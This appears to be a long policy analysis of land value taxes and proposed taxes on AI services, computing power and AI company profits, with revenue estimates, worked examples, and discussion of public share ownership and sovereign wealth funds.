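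The ruling settles that question of legality but leaves open whether the formula is accurate. The tax is meant to ignore what an owner chooses to do with a garden, but if nobody could build on the back of a plot, assessing that part at full value would be an error. Under the 30% rule, an official value can stand even if it is up to 43% above the true one. Such an overvaluation does little harm at a low tax rate, but with 5% interest and a 20% tax, it would push some bills above the land's rent. A designer who planned to raise the rate would need smaller valuation zones or cheaper appeals.

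Badische Zeitung (2026) reported that taxpayers' and owners' associations call it unfair that owners of houses with large gardens pay comparatively more under the formula. Südwest Presse's *Immobilien in Tübingen* (2026) reported that a court rejected a challenge to Tübingen's 2025 tax increase, but the local owners' association still opposes the increase. Some of the anger is therefore about how much a city collects rather than how it values land. The tax is too new to show any effect on construction or land prices.

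### Recent buyers

The strongest fairness objection concerns people who have just bought land. Someone who paid $200,000 for the site in the earlier example a day before the government announced a 2% tax would lose $57,000, while the seller, who may have owned it through decades of rising prices, would lose nothing. George's supporters reply that any change in policy creates losers, and that no one should have a permanent claim to income from something nobody made. This justifies taxing land in general, but not making the latest buyer bear the whole cost.

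Fully compensating landowners would use up all the revenue, because their total loss equals the present value of the tax. Tideman has proposed paying only for net losses, after counting the owner's gains from cuts in other taxes. If the buyer in the example saves $1,500 a year in income tax, worth $30,000 at 5% interest, her net loss is $27,000. He would also exclude gifts and inheritances, deduct past profits from selling land, and pay in instalments. Raising the tax rate slowly reduces owners' losses without any compensation payments.

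Distributional concerns might justify a lower rate even without compensation. Schwerhoff, Edenhofer and Fleurbaey (2022), in *Equity and Efficiency Effects of Land Value Taxation*, show that taxing land fully is best if only efficiency matters, but may not be once the model includes differences in how much land households own.

### Improvements and discoveries

Owners also increase the value of land by draining a field or levelling a slope, and after some years nobody can distinguish this work from the original site. Suppose a farmer can spend $10,000 on drainage that would raise the value of untaxed land by $12,000. If the tax takes half the rent, the value rises by only $6,000 and she doesn't do the work. Assessors could leave the drainage out of the valuation, or the government could pay a subsidy equal to the future tax on it, here $6,000. The subsidy requires an estimate of how much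 value the work added, so it suits large, documented projects best. For mining and soil erosion, the government needs to charge owners for the future tax it loses when they use up the land.

Discoveries raise a similar problem, because fewer people will look for copper if the tax takes most of the gain from finding it. Tideman and Mecherikunnel suggest rewarding the discovery with a public prize and then taxing the deposit heavily. Finding a better use for an ordinary site, such as noticing that a car park would be a good place for a clinic, also takes effort, but it would be hard to award a prize for that. A low tax probably discourages little of this effort, because a developer can still profit from the building. If the tax would take nearly all the rent, the lost effort is a good reason to leave owners a share.

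## How much a land tax could raise, now and with advanced AI

A 50% tax on land rent could raise about $0.75 trillion a year in the United States, roughly a seventh of federal revenue. The estimate depends on the total value of American land, which nobody knows precisely.

### What the land is worth

Case (2007), in *The Value of Land in the United States*, used mainly national statistics to value all American real estate in 2005 at $35.8 trillion, of which land was $11.9 trillion. Larson (2015) estimated land prices in many places and extrapolated from them to get $23 trillion for the 48 contiguous states in 2009, after property prices had crashed. *Accounting for land in the United States* (2020) has a similar scope but counts only private land, and gives $25.1 trillion for 2016.

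Kumhof and colleagues put the total much higher, at $45.5 trillion for 2015. They took the net worth of American households, $89.1 trillion, and subtracted the $43.6 trillion of buildings, machines and other things people had produced. The remainder includes land, but also anything else that makes a company worth more than its equipment, such as market power. The same method would now count part of the boom in AI shares as a rise in land value. Kumhof and colleagues think their figure is too low because official statistics overvalue old buildings on expensive sites.

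Figures from the property firm Savills give a rough check on the value of American land today. Connect CRE's *Real Estate Remains World's Most Valuable Asset; U.S. Leads in CRE* reports that Savills valued the world's real estate at $393.3 trillion at the start of 2025, with 20.7% of it in the United States. That makes American land and buildings together worth about $81 trillion. If land is a third of that, as in Case's estimate, it is worth about $27 trillion, and if land is half, about $41 trillion.

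The Center for Land Economics, which campaigns for land taxes, added up the value of California's land parcel by parcel and got $8.14 trillion, according to Progress and Poverty's *California Is Chasing Wealth That Has Feet* (2026). If all American land were worth $30 trillion, California would account for 27% of the total, a surprisingly large share for a state that produces about a seventh of the country's output. So $30 trillion is a cautious estimate for the whole country, unless the California figure is too high.

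### From price to revenue

At a 5% interest rate, land worth $30 trillion earns $1.5 trillion of rent a year. By the price formula from the previous section, a 5% tax on the land's value lowers its price to $15 trillion, so the tax raises $0.75 trillion a year, or half the rent. If the price stayed at $30 trillion, the tax would collect all the rent. The table gives amounts in trillions of dollars.

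| Tax rate | Land price after the tax | Revenue if prices stayed at $30 trillion | Actual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 15 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 10 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 6 | 6.0 | 1.2 |

American landowners already pay property tax of about 0.55% of their land's value, or $165 billion a year on $30 trillion of land. Adding five percentage points to that rate would raise about $710 billion a year on top of that.

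Expected rent growth lowers the first year's revenue further. If buyers pay $30 trillion for land because they expect rents to rise by 2% a year, rent today is only $0.9 trillion, and a 5% tax on land value raises $0.56 trillion in its first year and more each year after that.

A land tax lowers the price of land. Progress and Poverty wrongly applies the rate to the price before the tax when it suggests that a tax of about 1% would cover California's $87 billion health and human services budget. At 5% interest, that tax would raise about $68 billion, and covering the budget would take a rate of nearly 1.4%. The error hardly affects the paper's main proposal, a 0.25% tax, which would raise $19 billion instead of $20 billion.

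Other countries may have more land value to tax relative to GDP. In Australia, land is worth about 250% of GDP. At 5% interest it earns about 12.5% of GDP a year, and a 5% tax would collect about 6% of GDP. The same tax on $30 trillion of American land would collect about 2.4% of GDP. Land makes up nearly 60% of Britain's physical assets but only about 30% of Germany's. Denmark's municipal land tax, at an average rate of 2.7%, supplies just under 3% of the country's tax revenue.

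### Using the money to cut other taxes

Kumhof and colleagues propose a land tax that rises from 0.55% to 5.55% over 20 years and pays for income tax cuts. They tested it in a model of the American economy in which households choose how much to work and save, firms use labour, capital and land, and the government balances its budget every year. The tax rate on an extra dollar of capital income falls from 37% to below 10%, and the rate on wages from 27% to below 17%. In the model, output ends up 14.8% higher than it would otherwise have been, and households gain as much as they would from a permanent 3.4% rise in consumption.

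The price of land falls by 38%. This is less than the formula suggests, partly because the economy grows and partly because the reform also cuts the income tax on rent. At the lower price, the new land tax raises about 8.6% of the original GDP, compared with the 13.9% it would raise at the old price.

All of the extra output comes from the lower income taxes, which encourage people to work and invest more. The gain therefore depends heavily on how strongly people respond. Kumhof and colleagues assume an elasticity of labour supply of 0.75. Output rises by 9.9% if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 20.8% if it is 1.0. A government that used the land tax revenue to replace lost wage taxes would not get this boost, although it would avoid the harm from raising some other tax.

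The dispute over land's value matters less. When Kumhof and colleagues cut land's share of physical assets in their model from 51% to 40%, output still rises by 13.4%. The $25.1 trillion estimate implies a share of about 37%, slightly below the range they tested.

The model leaves out practical problems. It has no banks or mortgages, so a large fall in land prices causes no bankruptcies. It also assumes that assessors value every site correctly and that everyone believes the government will complete the 20-year schedule. The gains are also slow, with output only 9.9% higher after 30 years.

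Kumhof and colleagues cite a study of 21 OECD countries as broadly consistent with their result. The study found that moving 1% of tax revenue from income taxes to taxes on consumption and property raises long-run GDP by 0.25% to 1%. In their model, land's share of tax revenue rises by about 22 points, which would imply a GDP gain of roughly 5% to 22%. This range is wide, and it is extrapolated from modest reforms to a very large one.

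They also compare the land tax with a wealth tax that raises the same revenue by adding 2.5 percentage points to the tax on both land and capital. Under the wealth tax, output rises by 6.9%, less than half as much as under the land tax, and households gain the equivalent of 1.9% of consumption. The new tax on capital offsets the cut in the tax on capital income, so firms invest about as much as before. The comparison ignores wealth that owners would move abroad, and including it would make the wealth tax look worse.

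### Whether all taxes come out of land rent

Some followers of Henry George claim that all taxes come out of land rent. They argue that taxes on wages and profits reduce what people can pay for a site, so abolishing those taxes would raise rents by the same amount, and a land tax could then collect all the lost revenue.

The argument works for a small town that workers and companies can easily leave, because the cost of its taxes then falls on landowners, who can't move their land. It works less well for a country, because most people stay when their taxes rise.

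By Kumhof and colleagues' figures, American land earned about $1.8 trillion before tax in 2015, or 10% of GDP, while governments collected $4.4 trillion in taxes. Rents would have to more than double for a land tax to replace all of that revenue. In one of their simulations, the tax rate on land rent rises to 97%, which pays for cuts in other taxes worth about 8% of GDP. Output rises by 10.9%, and the model's equations then imply that rents rise by about 14%, or 1.4% of the original GDP. That is about a sixth of the rise needed to match the tax cuts. Rents would probably rise more in an economy open to foreign workers and investment, which the model leaves out.

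Even the most radical reform they consider raises only 55% of tax revenue from land. It taxes land at 20% of its price, abolishes income taxes and gets the rest from a 12.2% consumption tax. Property taxes, which also fall on buildings, supplied 42% of American government revenue in 1902, so there is a precedent for relying heavily on property.

Supporters of a land tax get larger revenue estimates by defining rent more broadly. One Australian estimate put land income at 20% of GDP in 2017, including gains in land prices. With land worth 250% of GDP, that is a return of 8% a year, which owners may earn during a property boom but a government can't count on. An earlier estimate put land income at 32% of GDP in 2005, enough to replace all Australian taxes.

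### What AI could do to land rents

Korinek and Lockwood expect taxes on land and other fixed resources to become more important as AI advances. Whether these taxes also raise more revenue depends on what people buy once machines have made most goods cheap.

Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy that uses its resources to make automated goods and everything else, and that has a fixed supply of something like land:

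land rent = k × (total resources − resources spent on automated goods)

In this model, k measures how much people value land compared with the other things they buy. Suppose k is 1, total resources are 100 and people spend 60 on automated goods, which leaves 40 for rent. Automation then cuts the price of those goods by 90%. If people buy five times as many, they spend 30 and rent rises to 70. If they buy fifteen times as many, they spend 90 and rent falls to 10. So cheaper automated goods don't guarantee high rents. The model is purely theoretical and has only one scarce good.

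Economists disagree about which outcome is more likely. In the interview with Patel, Trammell said that a Mongolian long ago might have expected automation to give people enough yurts and horses, leaving only singers to spend more on. Instead, people found new things to buy. Trammell expects them to keep doing so, which would limit land rents in Song's model. Imas thinks people will spend more on services in which they value human involvement. In one of his experiments, people paid more for a unique art print if a person had made it than if AI had. Workers would receive that kind of spending, though they might pay some of it to landlords.

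Trammell and Patel expect the share of income that goes to land and other natural resources to eventually approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories fill the world. About 5% of world income now goes to natural resources, excluding urban land, and Trammell and Patel see little sign that this share is rising.

City land could lose value in the meantime. Much of its price comes from being close to other people, and once factories need no workers, companies can build them anywhere. Trammell and Patel note that the price of a median American house, $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. They think the very rich might compete for the world's most beautiful beach, but probably not for ordinary houses around Kansas City.

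Data centres have sharply raised the price of some sites. One farmer refused developers' offer of $60,000 an acre for 261 acres (Ma 2026, *Farmer turns down $15.7 million offer from data center developers*). In Loudoun County, Virginia, 84 acres of farmland sold for $100 million, roughly ten times its value for farming (GlobeSt 2026). Microsoft paid about $3.75 million an acre in a neighbouring county in 2024 (tED magazine).

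Data centre land sales are still tiny relative to the total value of land. Data centres took 30% of American spending on development land in the first quarter of 2026, up from 19% a year earlier, but that spending bought only 16 parcels for $3.3 billion, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Site Demand Fuels Surging US Land Prices*. At that pace, developers would spend $13 billion a year, less than 0.05% of the $30 trillion in total land value. They are paying largely for power, grid connections and permission to build. A land tax would capture part of the premium they pay for these if assessors quickly revalued the farmland.

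House prices give mixed evidence. Fortune (2026) reports that luxury home prices in the San Francisco Bay Area have risen by 13.4% since November 2022, while prices of cheaper homes have fallen by 3.8%. Between 2020 and 2022, prices at every level had risen by about 20%. Daryl Fairweather, chief economist of the property firm Redfin, attributes the split to new AI fortunes and to office workers' worries about their jobs. The fall in cheaper homes' prices fits Trammell and Patel's view of ordinary houses, but rich buyers are still paying to live near an industry and its people. JLL, a property firm with an interest in such markets, finds in *AI driving deep divergence across real estate markets* that property in the cities most exposed to AI has been the most resilient. Neither source can show what would happen after full automation.

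Interest rates could affect a land tax's revenue as much as rents do. A 5% tax on the price of land takes half of a constant rent when the interest rate is 5%, but only a third when it is 10%. Trammell and Patel expect interest rates in a fully automated economy to be many times higher than 5%.

The next table assumes that American output has doubled and that rent was $1.5 trillion beforehand. Amounts are in trillions of dollars a year.

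| Rent's share of GDP | Rent | Revenue from a 5% tax at 5% interest | Revenue from a 5% tax at 10% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Stays the same | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Doubles | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

Revenue ranges from 0.8% to 4.8% of GDP, compared with 2.4% now. A government could protect its revenue against higher interest rates by raising the tax rate or by taxing the rent directly. If buyers also expected rents to grow faster, higher interest rates would have a smaller effect.

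### Who owns land and who owns shares

A land tax would mostly miss the people who gain most from AI. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022. Among the richest tenth, real estate makes up only 15% to 20% of wealth, and land less than 10%.

A homeowner with a mortgage is especially exposed to a fall in land prices. In an invented example, she has a $400,000 house, a $240,000 mortgage and $40,000 in savings, and land makes up half the value of the house. If a 5% tax halves the price of her land, she loses $100,000, or half of her $200,000 net worth. A richer owner with a tenth of her wealth in land loses 5% of her wealth. The founder from the earlier example, with $10 billion of shares, would owe about $625,000 a year if the land under her houses was worth $25 million before the tax halved its price. A 2% wealth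 tax would cost her $200 million a year.

The government can reverse this pattern through how it spends the revenue. If it divided $0.75 trillion equally, each American would receive about $2,200 a year. The homeowner would pay $5,000 in tax, but a family of four would receive about $8,800. Tenants would gain more, as long as landlords couldn't pass on the tax.

Kumhof and colleagues get a similar result from income tax cuts. In a version of their model that separates workers, capitalists and landlords, workers' consumption eventually rises by 25%. Landlords' consumption is almost 15% lower after 20 years, but less than 4% lower in the long run. An investor who owns both land and capital loses income overall only if land makes up at least 86% of the total.

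### A land tax beside the other taxes

The yields in the table come from reforms of very different sizes. The land tax would take half of all land rent, while the others would raise existing taxes or target a small group. All the figures are for the economy before transformative AI.

| Tax | Yield, % of GDP | Can the base leave? | How easy is valuation? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% land tax | about 2.4 in the United States, 6 in Australia | no | hard where few empty plots sell | mainly people who own land when the government announces the tax |
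| Higher top income tax | 0.1 to 1.3 extra | some people move, and more change the form or timing of their income | easy, since most income is already reported | high earners, but few billionaires |
| Yearly wealth tax | about 0.2 in past European taxes, about 2 in Holtzblatt's forecast for a US plan | yes, especially between regions | easy for listed shares, hard for private companies | the very wealthy, unless exemptions protect them |
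| 15% minimum corporate tax | 0.1 to 0.2 extra | profits, investment and headquarters can all move | total profit is fairly easy to measure, but its location is not | shareholders, workers and customers, in disputed shares |

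## Taxing AI services, computing power and AI profits, or owning shares in them

Because a land tax would hardly affect the owners of AI companies, many politicians and some of the companies want to tax AI directly or give the public shares in it. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali 2026) lists options ranging from water fees for data centres to taxes on layoffs. Most of them fall on consumption, capital or rent, so the earlier arguments about those tax bases apply to them.

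### What each proposal taxes

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, sort the best-known proposals into consumption taxes and taxes on capital. A charge on a consumer's chatbot subscription, or on a robot that cleans her house, is a consumption tax. It does not make it more expensive to build a model or to use one at work. A yearly charge on chips or robots is a tax on capital, so it discourages investment. They would save such yearly charges for an economy in which AI systems own most of the output. They disclose that Korinek holds an unpaid position on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic.

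A tax on computing power can raise its price considerably. In Albrecht's earlier example, a new AI machine has to earn 33% of its value a year. A yearly tax of 5% of the machine's value raises that to 38%, so the price of computing has to rise about 15% before anyone buys more machines.

Most AI tax bills in the US Congress would tax businesses. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes one from Representative Greg Casar, and Leddy summarises several others for Thomson Reuters. None of them has become law. The table adds an older idea from Xavier Oberson, a Swiss tax law professor.

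| Proposal | Charge | What it taxes |
|---|---|---|
| Casar | 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of AI revenue, whichever is more | AI sales, including sales to businesses |
| Salinas | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of data centre electricity | a business input |
| Wyden | a share of data centre operators' receipts, and no immediate write-offs | mainly capital |
| Oberson | tax on the salary a replaced worker would have earned | capital |
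| Sanders | half of an AI company's shares, once | existing wealth |

Andrea Salinas expects her electricity tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies that it would cover 176 billion kilowatt-hours.

Some supporters want these taxes to slow automation. The economist Simon Johnson has called a tax on computing power a sensible way to do that. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue that when it is costly to redistribute income, a government may do better to discourage machines that replace workers and encourage those that help them. Favouring some machines over others stops working once machines have made most labour nearly worthless, because no machine then raises wages much. Slowing automation also conflicts with raising money, because the tax collects less the more companies keep their workers, although the government still taxes those workers' wages. A Tax Policy Center commentary criticises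 the debate for turning to which tax to choose before lawmakers had said what they wanted to achieve.

Oberson's robot tax could also favor new businesses over existing ones. A shop that replaced three cashiers who each earned $30,000 would pay tax as if it still paid $90,000 in wages, while a new shop that opened with automatic tills might owe nothing because it had replaced nobody. Officials would also have to decide whether a machine replaces workers or makes them more productive, which the economist Spencer Bastani considers difficult in practice, according to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*.

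### A token tax inside a value added tax

A *token* is a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes, and AI companies already count tokens to bill their large customers. A country with a value added tax (VAT) can tax consumers' use of AI without a new system. A 20% VAT raises the price of a $20 chatbot subscription to $24.

An accountant who buys $100 of AI services pays $20 of VAT on them. She then charges her client $1,000 plus $200 of VAT, subtracts the $20 she has already paid and sends the tax office $180. The government receives $200 in total, which is 20% of her price before VAT. Because she gets back the VAT on the AI services, the tax gives her no reason to use more or less AI.

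If businesses can't reclaim the tax, it builds up with each sale. Suppose a model company sells $100 of AI services to a software company, which adds $100 of its own work and sells an AI bookkeeping tool to a payroll company. The payroll company adds another $100 and sells its AI service to a shop. If every sale is taxed at 3% and each seller passes the tax on in its price, the government collects $18.36. It would collect only $9 if a single company did all three steps, so the tax would encourage companies to merge. The shop's customers would also pay part of the tax in the price of goods that have nothing to do with AI.

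Rep. Greg Casar's bill deliberately taxes business use of AI. An op-ed from his office says an AI tax should target companies that profit from layoffs. According to his office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), the AI company normally pays the tax, but a business that runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, pays it instead if it uses the model to cut workforce costs. Tax officials would therefore have to establish why a company had installed the model.

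The bill's tax rates also rise with unemployment. The 2% and 3% rates apply when unemployment is 5% or lower. The higher rates would bring in more money if AI caused mass layoffs, but they would also apply in a recession unrelated to AI, when businesses could least afford them.

The unit to be taxed is also hard to define. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) quotes Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, asking how anyone would identify one token. Senator Mark Kelly's bill instead defines a unit of computing as 10 kilobytes of data, according to a column that Leahey (2026) quotes. Under that definition, a 10-megabyte photograph counts as 1,000 units and a 10,000-character contract as one.

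A fixed tax per unit also becomes a larger share of the price as AI gets cheaper. A tax of $1 per million tokens is 10% of the price when a million tokens cost $10, and 100% when they cost $1. Casar's bill avoids this by taxing value. He said in an interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog that he chose the higher of two measures so that companies couldn't escape the tax by redefining a token.

### Whether the base is large enough

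In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, Michel argues that AI taxes can't raise much revenue. He cites an optimistic projection of $1.4 trillion in AI spending in 2027. Even a 100% tax on all of it, with no change in behaviour, would not cover the federal deficit, about $2 trillion in fiscal 2026. He expects high rates to shrink the tax base and move AI development abroad.

His comparison with the deficit sets too high a standard, since even the corporate income tax, which raised about $450 billion in fiscal 2025, would not meet it. But more realistic rates lead to a similar conclusion. A 3% tax on the whole $1.4 trillion would raise $42 billion, or 0.8% of federal revenue. For a 3% tax to raise 1% of GDP, AI sales would have to reach about $10 trillion, roughly a third of the present economy.

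Current company accounts also support him. On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the document an American company submits to the regulator before it first sells shares to the public. The filing shows revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). A 3% tax on that revenue would raise about $490 million.

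A tax on profit would currently raise nothing from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Ramzanali notes that they pay no federal corporate income tax because they aren't profitable. Accounting losses may include non-cash charges, so they don't show exactly when a company will start to owe tax. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, describes Anthropic's business as booming, but with a "$441 billion asterisk" for its commitments.

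If AI services are cheap, a tax on them has a small base even if AI replaces many workers. In Price and Suresh's earlier example, competition cut the price of $100 of work to $10, and the government lost $30 of tax on the worker's pay. A 3% tax on the $10 would collect 30 cents, and replacing the lost $30 would take a 300% rate.

Whether the tax base would move abroad depends on the tax. Michel's warning applies to a tax on American data centres, because their owners could build new ones elsewhere. A tax on AI services sold to American consumers would apply wherever the servers are. Business use would be harder to tax, because a company could run an open-weight model on its own machines.

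The computer scientist Serena Booth, who supports Casar's bill, defends it as insurance. She argues that the tax will raise little if forecasts of mass job losses are wrong, and will raise the money displaced workers need if they are right. The first claim is convincing, but the tax would raise enough for displaced workers only if rates were much higher than 2% or 3%, or if AI companies could charge far more than their costs. If they could charge that much, a tax on their profits would raise money without discouraging anyone from using AI.

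### The rents of AI companies

Korinek and Lockwood expect several kinds of rent to grow with AI. Rents from radio spectrum and satellite orbits are easy to tax because both are limited and a government can collect much of the expected rent in advance by auctioning the right to use them. Rents from unique data are harder to tax. A tax on the income from existing records that nobody could collect again would discourage nothing, but the same tax would discourage companies from gathering new ones.

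Monopoly profits are potentially the largest of these rents. A government could tax them, or it could reduce them through competition law, which would lower prices for customers but leave less to tax. Chip makers may also earn large rents. Taxing those rents does not reduce the supply of chips, but taxing the companies that buy the chips does.

Michel thinks no new tax is necessary, because the taxes on company profits and on shareholders already reach unusually high returns. The rates large technology companies pay suggest otherwise. Ramzanali cites figures from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a think tank that favours higher taxes on companies, showing that in 2025 Amazon paid an effective federal rate of 1.4%, Microsoft 2.4%, Meta 3.6% and Alphabet 7.9%. Those four and Nvidia received $75 billion of federal tax breaks that year.

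Michel is right that immediate write-offs mostly delay tax rather than cancel it. If a company deducts the full cost of a server at once and takes no other deduction, it pays no tax on the normal return and 21% on any return above that, as under the cash-flow tax described earlier.

American companies can also deduct interest, within limits, and the two deductions together amount to a subsidy. If a company borrows at 5% to buy a server, writes off the whole cost and deducts the interest at a 21% tax rate, the server has to earn only 3.95% to be worth buying. Bret Bogenschneider, an accounting professor, has suggested phasing out interest deductions on borrowing for AI and robots. That would remove the subsidy and bring the corporate tax closer to a cash-flow tax, though a rule limited to AI would again require a definition of AI.

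The hardest problem is risk, because a high profit may contain no rent, as the earlier example of ten ventures showed. Suppose a company spends $100 billion to develop a model that will be either worthless or worth $525 billion a year later, and it succeeds. If investors thought success had a one-in-five chance, their expected payoff was $105 billion, which is a normal 5% return with no rent. If they thought it had a one-in-two chance, a value of $210 billion would have been enough to persuade them to invest, so the other $315 billion is rent. The tax office sees the same $525 billion in both cases and cannot observe the odds.

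A *windfall profits tax*, which applies to profits above a set return, treats both companies alike. It is too heavy for the company whose model was less likely to succeed, and investors will avoid similar risks in future. A 50% cash-flow tax doesn't require anyone to know the odds. The government bears $50 billion of the cost through the deduction and collects $262.5 billion if the model succeeds. If the chance of success is one in five, the government expects to get back $52.5 billion, which is its stake plus 5%. If the chance is one in two, it expects $131.25 billion, and the extra $78.75 billion is half of the expected rent.

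This again requires the government to pay its share of the loss when a model fails. At a 21% rate, the refund on a loss as large as Anthropic's would be about $17 billion, if the whole loss counted for tax. Few legislatures would send that much to an AI company. The usual alternative is to let the company deduct the loss from later profits, but without interest this is worth much less than a refund. At 5% interest, an $80 billion loss deducted ten years later is worth only as much as a loss of about $49 billion deducted today.

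### When AI systems own and reinvest most output

All these taxes depend on people eventually receiving and spending what AI produces. Korinek and Lockwood also consider an economy in which AI systems own the capital, use part of the output for their own purposes and reinvest the rest. Wages and human consumption are then too small to support a government. The same problem arises if a few people own all the AI systems and already have everything they want to buy.

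They compare this economy to a growing forest. The government takes a fixed fraction τ of the stock each year and gives it to people, and the rest grows. A higher τ gives people more now and less later, because the payment t years from now is proportional to τ × (1 − τ)^t.

People give next year's consumption a weight β relative to this year's, with 0.96 a common estimate, so they care slightly more about this year. The model assumes that a 1% rise in consumption adds the same amount to well-being whether people are rich or poor. Apart from terms the tax doesn't affect, total well-being is then:

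ln τ / (1 − β) + β × ln(1 − τ) / (1 − β)²

The first term is the gain from a larger share of the stock every year, and the second is the loss from a smaller stock in future. Their sum is greatest when:

τ = 1 − β

If β is 0.96, the government should take 4% a year. This rate does not depend on how fast the AI economy grows, because faster growth raises future payments by the same proportion at any tax rate.

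That convenient result depends on the assumption about well-being. Let σ be the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, introduced earlier, and G the amount that one unit of capital becomes in a year before tax. The general formula is:

τ = 1 − β^σ × G^(σ − 1)

The first formula assumes σ is 1, but Korinek and Lockwood regard values below 1 as more realistic. With σ at 0.5 and G at 1.2 (growth of 20% a year before tax), the best tax rate is about 11%. At this σ, people dislike being poor today while their descendants are far richer, so the government taxes more at the start.

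The table applies three rates to a stock of 100 that grows by 20% a year before tax. The last rate takes all the growth.

| Yearly tax | Payment in year 1 | Payment in year 15 | Payment in year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4.8 | 35 | 291 |
| 10.6% | 12.7 | 34 | 99 |
| 16.7% | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The 4% applies to the whole stock after growth and takes about a quarter of that growth, so it is closer to a heavy wealth tax than to a 4% income tax.

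Patience matters less than the first formula suggests. If people cared almost equally about every year, that formula would give a rate near zero, and people would put off consuming almost indefinitely. With σ at 0.5, the rate would still be about 9%.

The model assumes that AI systems reinvest the same share of output whatever the tax, and that a government can measure everything they own and make them pay. The last assumption is the weakest, because an economy in which people own almost nothing might not have such a government. That is a reason to set up the tax or acquire the assets earlier.

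Corporate tax is the obvious starting point because it already applies to legal entities that aren't people. The law professor Reuven Avi-Yonah also expects companies to put autonomous AI systems inside corporate shells to limit their liability. But today's corporate tax would collect little, because a company that spends all its revenue on new data centres and writes them off at once reports no profit, however fast it grows. Korinek and Lockwood therefore say the tax would have to cover everything the AI systems accumulate.

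### Shares instead of taxes

A government that owns shares receives more if AI companies become enormously profitable, which is when taxes on wages might fail. Korinek and Lockwood see this as insurance. A **sovereign wealth fund** (a state-owned investment fund) would hold the shares for the public.

How the government acquires shares in AI companies matters more than who holds them. If it buys $100 billion of shares at the market price, it has exchanged cash for something worth the same, and it comes out ahead only if the companies do better than investors already expect. Bought shares are therefore useful as insurance, but to raise new revenue, the government has to get shares for less than they are worth, as a gift or a tax.

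A **windfall clause** is a company's voluntary promise to share exceptional profits. If a company promised half of any yearly profit above $300 billion and earned $500 billion, it would pay $100 billion. The promise costs little while such profits seem unlikely, so the best time to ask for it is early. But it binds only the companies that sign, and a company that reinvests everything could avoid reporting the profit.

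**Universal basic capital** gives shares directly to individuals. It spreads ownership without a state fund, as long as people don't sell.

In April 2026 OpenAI published a policy paper that proposed a public wealth fund and higher taxes on capital gains and company profits, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI has also discussed donating 1% to 5% of its shares during more than a year of talks with the White House, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. In June President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, though Anthropic was staying out of the plan, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). In July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that all the leading AI companies give 5%, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to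 give the US government* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has instead suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of models.

Senator Bernie Sanders's June 2026 bill would make AI companies give half their shares to a sovereign wealth fund. The fund would be worth about $7 trillion and could at first pay everyone in the United States more than $1,000 a year, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. If the companies gave 5% instead, the fund would be worth $700 billion and could pay people about $100 a year each.

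An essay from the LPE Project explains that a company could pay this tax by issuing new shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the fund. This takes no cash, so even a company that loses money can pay. The existing owners bear the cost because their stake in the company falls by half. The essay cites a 1929 Supreme Court ruling that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells.

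The $1,000 payments would be harder to make than the fund's size suggests. They would total $350 billion a year, or 5% of the fund, and large technology companies pay out little of their profit as dividends. The fund would have to sell shares every year or use its votes to demand larger dividends. The public would also bear half of any fall in the companies' value because it would own half of each company, although Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, would bear the loss.

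The bill would apply to companies with more than $200 million of yearly AI revenue, according to Quartz (2026). A company just above that threshold would lose half its shares, so some companies would stop growing or split up to stay below it. If the tax also covered companies that crossed the threshold later, it would discourage new companies. In the earlier example with a one-in-five chance of success, investors would then need a successful model to be worth $1,050 billion instead of $525 billion.

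Altman's earlier plan was gentler. In a 2021 essay he proposed a yearly tax of 2.5% on the value of large companies, paid in shares, and on the value of private land, paid in cash. The proceeds would be divided equally among all adults. Collecting the tax in shares avoids two of the main problems of a wealth tax, because a company can hand over 2.5% of its shares without being valued or needing cash. After ten years the public would have received 22% of each company, and after 28 years about half.

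The company part of Altman's plan is still a tax on capital. Like any flat wealth tax, it takes a smaller share of higher returns, half of a 5% return but only an eighth of a 20% one. If rents stay constant and the interest rate is 5%, the land part would take a third of the rent. On $30 trillion of American land, it would raise about $0.5 trillion a year once the tax had lowered land prices.

Norway and Alaska are the usual models for a public fund, but both built theirs from oil money. Cameron (2026) argues in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that technology companies are too different for the comparison to hold. An oil fund can spread its money across thousands of companies, while a fund made of AI shares would rise and fall in value with one industry unless it sold those shares.

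The government would also regulate the companies it partly owned. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies may want a public stake as insurance against regulation and competition. Sanders's bill would give the voting rights to an independent commission that could block harmful decisions, but the commission would also manage the money. If a new safety rule lowered AI share prices by 10%, a $7 trillion fund would lose $700 billion, equal to two years of payments to the public.

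## Getting a tax on the rich passed and kept

A well-designed tax raises nothing if voters reject it, a court strikes it down or the next government repeals it. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on several taxes aimed at the rich. Californians rejected the billionaire tax and banned new state taxes on wealth, but they also made higher income tax rates on top earners permanent. Voters in Washington and Colorado also backed higher taxes on large incomes.

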